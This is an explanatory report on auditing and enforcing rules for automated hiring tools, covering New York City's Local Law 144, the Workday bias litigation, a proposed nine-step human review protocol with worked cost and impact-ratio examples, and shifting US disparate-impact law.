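New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to check employers' use of hiring software. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, lists employers' duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Before using a covered tool, an employer must make sure an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these.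 The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio and requires no action after a bad result, although discrimination law still applies. It also doesn't require anyone to read an application, so an employer could comply with it while its software rejects thousands of people without human review.

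Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much the employer relies on it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) quotes the city's definition, which covers a tool if the employer relies on its score, ranking or similar output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law would cover a tool if an employer gave its fit score 40% of the weight, the applicant's answers 35% and the CV 25%. It would not cover the same software at a second employer that gave the score 33%, the answers 34% and the CV 33%.

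Employers decide for themselves which description fits. Nobody outside the organisation can see the weights, and a hiring manager who forms an overall impression may not know them either. The law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion.

Wright and colleagues tested what a jobseeker could find. In autumn 2023, 155 student investigators searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked company websites and job listings but didn't submit applications.

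| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs listed | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such jobs listed | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These counts don't measure how many employers broke the law, because an employer with nothing on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates, and some employers may have sent notices only to applicants.

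Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published impact ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination suit. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The posted audits are therefore probably more favourable than the unposted ones.

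### The Comptroller's audit and the changes of 2026

The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

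DCWP reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data. DCWP had taken the companies from published lists of employers that had already posted audits, so it was checking the employers most willing to comply. Even a perfect review of them would have missed every employer that had posted nothing.

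Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller found that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why complaints were so rare. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the main findings matches theirs.

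Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, has since become DCWP's commissioner, in 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money, staff and technical capacity. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, names algorithmic decisions among DCWP's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These changes should help if DCWP also starts looking for employers that have posted nothing, which it has refused to do. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own staff but leaves private employers' duties unchanged.

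A regulator could avoid much of New York's difficulty by requiring every employer that uses a tool to score or rank applicants to register it, including employers that think they are exempt. Those employers would have to give their reasons for claiming an exemption, and inspectors would have a list to sample from.

### Why an audit of the tool misses the routine

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 bias audits posted up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that few ratios were low, because each audit contains many ratios.

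For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers rarely use the median as their pass mark. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, so the impact ratio in the audit is 0.85. If the employer invites only the top tenth of applicants, it invites about 11.7% of the men and 8.3% of the women, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

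Reviewers change the figures again. In the following invented example, two offices use the same tool, and their reviewers may reinstate people it rejected.

| | Men invited, of 1,000 | Women invited, of 1,000 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| After review in the Manhattan office | 600 | 550 | 0.92 |
| After review in the Brooklyn office | 650 | 460 | 0.71 |

An audit of the tool would give both offices the same figure of 0.80. To see that the reviewers in Brooklyn were widening the gap, the employer needs each office's selection rates for both the tool's recommendations and the final decisions.

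New York's audits are even further from an employer's own practice, because the rules let employers pool their data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random-number generator. Cen and Alur (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024) point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

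Missing data make the ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they resembled the other applicants, 28% could be. The first assumption is unlikely, as the researchers acknowledge, but even the second leaves many passing results in doubt.

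### How a routine decays

An employer can follow a routine carefully in January and have abandoned it by June without changing a word of the written version.

Bulk approval is the simplest way to skip reading each application. A recruiter ticks a page of applicants and rejects them all with one click, which leaves dozens of decisions with the same time stamp. She may have read the applications first and saved her decisions for the end, so the inspector should compare the time stamps with the times she opened each file.

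Inspectors can easily find copied reasons by counting identical text. However, "Lacks required experience" may be true of 200 people, so somebody has to read a sample of their CVs. Counting would also miss reasons written by a language model, which can produce 200 differently worded ones in seconds. A better record is a link to the line of the application that supports the reason, because an inspector can check whether that line exists and is relevant.

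Managers may also set an override quota, either to protect the tool's reputation or to prove that reviewers are active. Without a quota, weekly override counts vary by chance. If a recruiter reviews 100 files a week and has a 5% chance of overriding each recommendation, she will make exactly five overrides in about 18% of weeks. The chance of her doing so five weeks in a row is about 1 in 5,000. Weekly counts that never vary, or overrides that cluster on Friday afternoon, are a good reason to ask for the manager's emails and the bonus rules.

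Sometimes an employer stops following the routine without anyone there deciding to. For example, the employer may have set the tool to hide scores until the reviewer records a judgement, and an update may then restore the provider's default screen, which shows the score at the top. An inspector would discover this by checking the log of what appeared on screen or a dated history of the settings, or by sitting beside a recruiter for ten minutes.

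An update can also make the reviewers' training obsolete, for example if the new version reads foreign qualifications correctly but penalises career breaks. The inspector can compare the date of each version with the date of each reviewer's last training, and the employer can repeat its test with seeded errors. Both checks require knowing which version was in use. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number. Some employers also overwrote the old audit when they posted the new one.

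### Comparing the enforcement routes

| Route | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's inspection | The inspector can demand logs and choose the files | It is expensive, so most employers will seldom see an inspector |
| Public reporting | It is cheap, and outsiders can compare employers | Employers control what they report |
| Independent audit | The auditor may have technical skill and access to the system | The employer or provider usually pays the auditor |
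| Complaints | They identify particular faults | Applicants seldom know what the software did |
| Discrimination suit | A court can order disclosure and award damages | It takes years, and a broken routine is not in itself discrimination |

New York relied on public reporting, audits and complaints, and each depended on the others. An applicant could hardly complain about a missing audit without knowing that the employer used a covered tool. A separate state audit criticised the city government for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

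Random inspections should therefore come first, even if there are few of them. An employer that expects an inspector to pick 30 files has a reason to keep all its files properly. Audits and published figures can then help the regulator choose more employers to visit. None of this evidence shows whether enforcement makes hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether Local Law 144 was reducing or increasing discrimination.

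### Mobley v. Workday

The largest American test of enforcement through discrimination law doesn't depend on any AI law. Derek Mobley sued the HR software provider Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the federal court in northern California provisionally let other applicants join his age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law to proceed (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

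On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, which also cover race, sex and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that it is only a software vendor, that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, and that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. The court has not yet ruled and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

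A good log would help settle much of this. A record of what appeared on screen would show whether a recruiter saw a score for a particular applicant, and a record of her review would help show who really decided. Without such records, both sides must argue from outcomes. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for either side, since most applications end in rejection or silence. The court would learn more from comparing selection rates by age, but Workday says the data handed over do not include applicants' ages.

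Even if the plaintiffs win, review routines might not improve, because the court could award damages or order changes to the software without specifying how long a recruiter must spend on a file.

### Objections to monitoring reviewers

Reviewers may reasonably object that a log designed to protect applicants can become a tool for managing staff. An employer can use a record of every pause to see who is slow, who has taken a long break and perhaps who is ill. If managers use the log to make reviewers work faster, the reviews will get worse.

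Employers can address this by logging less and restricting who sees the logs. The five records in the table above don't require recording keystrokes, webcam footage or anything outside the review software. The employer can replace reviewers' names with codes, let each reviewer see her own records, and ban the use of reading times in decisions about pay. An inspector would need the names only after finding a problem. These measures won't fully reassure a recruiter who works alone, since a code can't hide who she is.

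Some individual records are still worth keeping. People in the 2018 monitoring experiment checked more carefully when they expected feedback on their own performance, and one person who approves everything in bulk may not show up in an office average.

Keeping the logs adds little work. Software can record times and screens automatically. If each written reason takes ten seconds, writing reasons for 10,000 applications adds about 28 hours to 833 hours of reading. A small employer may struggle more with storing the logs securely and answering an inspector's questions, so a regulator should require software providers to build in the logs.

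Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Deleting them quickly protects reviewers and applicants, whose CVs may contain details about their health or family. But the proposed classes in the Workday case cover six years of applications, and a log deleted after twelve months would not help someone who learned in the third year that software had scored her. A reasonable compromise is to delete the CV once the deadline for a claim has passed, and then keep only a short record of the applicant's code, the software version, what the reviewer saw, and the decision.

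## A review protocol for employment screening, with numbers

A standard for employers could combine the recommendations so far into one procedure. Each of the nine steps below ends with a note on its support. *Outcome evidence* means studies measured job performance or another real result. *Laboratory evidence* means people judged test cases. *Judgement only* means nobody has shown that the step improves hiring.

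### The nine steps

1. **Fix the criteria.** Before advertising, someone who knows the job lists its main tasks, the few criteria an applicant must meet to do them, and what counts as evidence for each. The list also says how many criteria are enough for an interview. *Outcome evidence.*
2. **Check the tool.** Before first use and after every update, the employer checks that the tool scores only the listed criteria, gets evidence that its scores predict performance in similar jobs, and tries it on applications with known answers. *Judgement only.*
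3. **Divide the files.** The tool marks each application as above or below the pass mark and sends nothing to applicants. The employer draws at least a tenth of the applications below the mark at random and mixes in some from above it. *Judgement only.*
4. **Read before the score.** A trained reviewer who had no part in buying or configuring the tool reads these files without seeing any score, rank or colour. Her quota allows at least four minutes per file. *Laboratory evidence for the order, judgement only for the four minutes.*
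5. **Record the decision and the reason.** She marks each criterion as met or not met and links each mark to a line of the application. The rule from step 1 turns her marks into "interview" or "reject". *Outcome evidence for using a fixed rule, judgement only for the links.*
6. **Restore applicants.** If her result is "interview" and the tool rejected the applicant, the applicant goes through, provided that the result depends on a fact anyone can check, such as a licence. Otherwise a second reviewer decides, without seeing the first result or the score. Reviewers can't reject people whom the tool advanced. *Judgement only.*
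7. **Estimate the remaining errors.** From this sample and earlier ones, the employer estimates how many suitable people the tool rejects. If reading the remaining rejections is worth the cost, it does so. *Judgement only.*
8. **Compare groups.** The employer calculates each group's selection rate after the tool's decision and again after review, for each office. It looks for the cause of any gap but never changes a person's result because of their group. *Judgement only.*
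9. **Tell the applicant.** The email with the result says that software scored the application, lists the data it extracted, and gives the applicant ten days to ask for a different person to read it. The employer replies within ten more days. If the review exposes a fault in the tool, the employer looks for other applicants it affected. *Judgement only.*

In Britain, rejections that no person reviews would still count as automated decisions under the ICO's interpretation, so they need the legal safeguards. Step 9 provides most of these.

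Yes-or-no "kill questions" are an exception. The ICO doesn't count their results as decisions, because the software only applies a fixed rule. An applicant who fails one may have no right to a human review, so the person who writes the list in step 1 should allow a kill question only for something the job can't be done without.

### Why the criteria come first

The best evidence that a simple routine improves hiring comes from research on interviews. In a *structured* interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a fixed guide. An *unstructured* interview is closer to an ordinary conversation.

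In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined decades of studies on how well selection methods predict job performance. They discussed the practical lessons in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The table compares the average correlations from the 2022 paper with those in a widely cited 1998 review. Results vary between workplaces, so the last column gives a value that the true correlation should exceed in about nine out of ten.

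| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in about nine in ten workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, an employer that accepts the top-scoring half of applicants would reject about 36 of every 100 people in the better half of performers if it scored applicants by structured interviews, 44 by unstructured interviews, and 48 by years of experience.

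The revised figures are lower because they use a smaller statistical correction. The people an employer hires tend to have similar, high scores, which weakens the measured correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust it upwards. According to Sackett and colleagues, earlier reviews took a large adjustment from studies that tested applicants and applied it to studies that tested existing staff, whose range of scores is usually not much narrower than that of applicants. About 80% of the studies tested existing staff.

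Other psychologists replied that the revision underrates mental ability tests because it depends on too many subjective choices, especially the decision to make no correction when the size of the correction is unknown. That dispute matters to an employer choosing between a mental ability test and an interview, but it hardly affects step 1, because structured interviews outperform unstructured ones in both sets of estimates. Another reply, *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023), stresses that a selection method is not the same as the quality it measures. A structured interview about the wrong qualities could still select the wrong people.

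The evidence is also indirect, because it concerns interviews rather than CV screening and compares studies of two methods instead of assigning employers to one or the other. Sackett and colleagues couldn't tell whether structured interviews work as well for applicants without experience, which matters for graduate schemes. They also didn't cover newer methods such as automated video interviews.

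Even so, the figures give employers a practical reason to be careful about using experience as a criterion. Software can easily check for "five years in a warehouse", but that is a weak guide to performance. A criterion such as "can plan a shift for 20 people" is much closer to the job, although it is harder to check.

Step 2 has less support. The research Campion reviewed covers how well the tools predict performance, not whether an employer's own checks lead to better hires.

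### One thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 are suitable. The tool advances 240 people, of whom 160 are suitable. It rejects 760, of whom 40 are suitable. Reviewers spend four minutes on each file. They restore 75% of the suitable people whose files they read and 5% of the unsuitable ones. These numbers are hypothetical.

The costs are those used earlier: £200 for losing a suitable applicant, £50 for a needless interview, and 50p a minute for the reviewer.

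| | No review | Random 10% of rejections | All rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | 0 | 76 | 760 |
| Reading time | 0 | 5 hours | 51 hours |
| Suitable people in those files | 0 | About 4 | 40 |
| Suitable people restored | 0 | About 3 | 30 |
| Unsuitable people restored | 0 | About 4 | 36 |
| Suitable people still rejected | 40 | About 37 | 10 |
| Net benefit | £0 | About £270 | £2,680 |

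The full review saves £6,000 by restoring 30 suitable people, and costs £1,800 in needless interviews and £1,520 in reading time. The reading times exclude the advanced applications that step 3 mixes in. Adding all 240 to the full review would take another 16 hours and cost £480. The reviewer would still know that the tool had rejected about three-quarters of the applications, but not which ones.

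To estimate the tool's errors from a 10% sample, the employer can't simply count the people whom reviewers restore, because more than half of them are unsuitable. In the symbols used earlier, where *c* is the catch rate and *s* the spoiling rate,

share of rejections that were wrong = (share restored − *s*) / (*c* − *s*)

On average, reviewers would restore 8.7% of the sample. The formula gives (0.087 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05), or about 5.3%, which matches the true figure of 40 people out of 760. The employer can get *c* and *s* from a test with seeded errors.

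One sample of 76 files is too small to make this estimate very useful. Because of chance, the result would be compatible with anything from no wrong rejections to more than 100. Combining samples from ten similar campaigns would narrow the range to roughly 20 to 60, which is why step 7 does so.

The full review also requires more interviews, 306 instead of 240. If the employer can hold only 240 and picks them at random from the 306 candidates, it will interview about 149 suitable people, 11 fewer than with no review, because 67% of the people the tool advanced are suitable, compared with 45% of those the reviewers restored. An employer with a fixed number of interviews should either use another short test to choose among the 306 or spend the reading time on improving the tool.

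### Two groups and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 600 of the applicants belong to one group and 400 to another. The tool advances 165 from the first group and 75 from the second. The effect of the full review depends on which 66 people the reviewers restore.

| | First group advanced | Second group advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 165 (27.5%) | 75 (18.8%) | 0.68 |
| Plus 33 from each group | 198 (33.0%) | 108 (27.0%) | 0.82 |
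| Plus 38 and 28 | 203 (33.8%) | 103 (25.8%) | 0.76 |
| Plus 46 and 20 | 211 (35.2%) | 95 (23.8%) | 0.68 |

In the third row, reviewers restore the same share of each group's rejected applicants, and the ratio still rises to 0.76. A higher ratio after review is therefore weak evidence that reviewers have corrected a bias. In the last row, they restore 10.6% of the first group's rejected applicants and only 6.2% of the second's, and the employer should find out why. Reviewing a 10% sample would restore only six or seven people, too few to change the ratio much.

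The 0.8 figure comes from the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb. The EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted it with three other agencies in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure disproportionately excludes that group.

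Passing this test doesn't guarantee that an employer is safe. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. When reviewers restore 33 people from each group, the ratio of 0.82 passes, but the gap between 33% and 27% is still statistically significant by a small margin (p = 0.04).

The choice of criteria can affect the impact ratio more than reviewers do. Sackett and colleagues report that white Americans score higher than Black Americans on average, by 0.23 standard deviations in structured interviews and 0.79 in mental ability tests. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and half of the white applicants pass, the impact ratio for Black applicants would be about 0.82 for the interview and 0.43 for the test. Some of these averages come from people who were not applicants, so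 an employer's own figures could be quite different.

### The rule's legal standing in the United States

The law underlying the four-fifths rule is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, though the rule itself was never part of a statute. Title VII covers discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has interpreted it as also covering *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice excludes one group more than another. Congress added a procedure for such claims to the Act in 1991. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this can still lose if it refuses an equally effective alternative that causes a smaller gap.

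The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools. Federal policy has since reversed. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026) reports that President Trump told the government in 2025 to reconsider investigations based on disparate impact.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. In the office's view, disparate impact should count only where it points to likely intentional discrimination, and selection tests are presumptively job-related. The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts don't have to follow it. It also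 doesn't address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute.

The EEOC now plans to withdraw the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In October it sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A separate plan to end the related record-keeping duties was still at the proposal stage in July.

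Title VII would still apply if the guidelines were withdrawn. The National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and that employers would lose an accepted method of defending their tests. It advises employers to keep their validation records and to analyse group results through a lawyer, which makes the analysis more likely to stay confidential.

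Step 8 therefore needs care in the United States. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an employer discriminates intentionally if it changes a practice, even a neutral one, to alter racial balance. An employer with a ratio of 0.68 could be sued for keeping its pass mark or for lowering it to help one group. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

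The safer response is to look for a mistake worth correcting no matter whom it affects. The tool may be misreading a certificate, or giving weight to years of experience that the job doesn't need. Both sides of the legal dispute should be able to accept Step 1. When the federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its own regulations in July, it kept the requirement that selection be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job.

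In Britain, the ICO found that only a few employers regularly reviewed their results for bias. It now expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Monthly reviews suit a company that hires all year, but one with a single annual campaign should check for bias before it sends the results.

### When the review stops being worth its cost

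The full review gains £2,680 in the example. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | Suitable people restored | Unsuitable people restored | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 36 | £2,680 |
| Reviewers defer more and restore only 40% of suitable people | 16 | 36 | −£120 |
| A more accurate tool wrongly rejects 20 people, not 40 | 15 | 37 | −£370 |
| Reviewers restore 32% of unsuitable people, not 5% | 30 | 230 | −£7,040 |
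| Losing a suitable applicant costs £100, not £200 | 30 | 36 | −£320 |

The review reaches its break-even point when reviewers restore about 42% of the suitable people they read, or when the tool wrongly rejects about 22 people. Reviewers who defer to the tool may restore fewer people, both suitable and unsuitable. If both rates fall in proportion, the review reaches its break-even point when reviewers restore about 27% of the suitable people and 1.8% of the unsuitable people.

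The fourth row is the most worrying, because 32% is the error rate Cecil and colleagues found among HR employees who had no advice. The protocol gives reviewers more time and requires evidence for each criterion, which may help, but nobody has shown that this lowers the error rate to 5%. An employer should measure its reviewers' error rate before paying for a full review, which stops being worthwhile when that rate reaches about 12%.

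The example also assumes an unusually good tool. If scores correlate with performance at 0.40, as in the research Campion reviewed, and both follow a bell curve, a tool that advances 240 of 1,000 applicants would advance only about 87 of the best 200 and reject the other 113. A full review would then gain about £13,800 with the original reviewers, and about £3,500 even with reviewers as error-prone as those HR employees.

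Most employers should therefore start with the sample and the reviewer tests, and pay for a full review only if both give good results, unless a regulator requires one for the applicants' sake.

### Small employers and very high volumes

A shop with 60 applicants for one job could read every application in four hours, so it hardly needs a tool to reject anyone. A one-tenth sample of 45 rejections would be four or five files, far too few to estimate anything. The shop should keep steps 1, 4, 5 and 9, and use software only to organise the applications. If it does let a tool reject people, somebody should read every rejected application.

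A small employer may not have a reviewer who is independent of the hiring manager. Two managers could review each other's applicants, or a trade association could supply a second reviewer. The employer would have to rely on the provider or the association for step 2. For step 8, it can combine several years of results, since the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

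At the other extreme, the same tool would reject 76,000 of an employer's 100,000 applicants. Reading all the rejected applications would take about 5,070 hours, or roughly a year's work for three recruiters. Even if the employer could afford that, the review would add 6,600 people to the interview list, which few employers could handle.

Such an employer can measure the tool's errors by reading a random sample of 2,000 rejections instead of a tenth of them, because precision depends mainly on the number of files read. The sample would take 133 hours to read and would estimate the share of wrong rejections to within about 1.8 percentage points, provided that the employer knows its reviewers' own error rates. It should include enough files from each office, type of job and version of the tool.

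At this scale, finding the cause of an error matters more than reinstating the applicant in the sample, because correcting one fault can help many other applicants. The employer can then use any remaining reading time on applications just below the pass mark.
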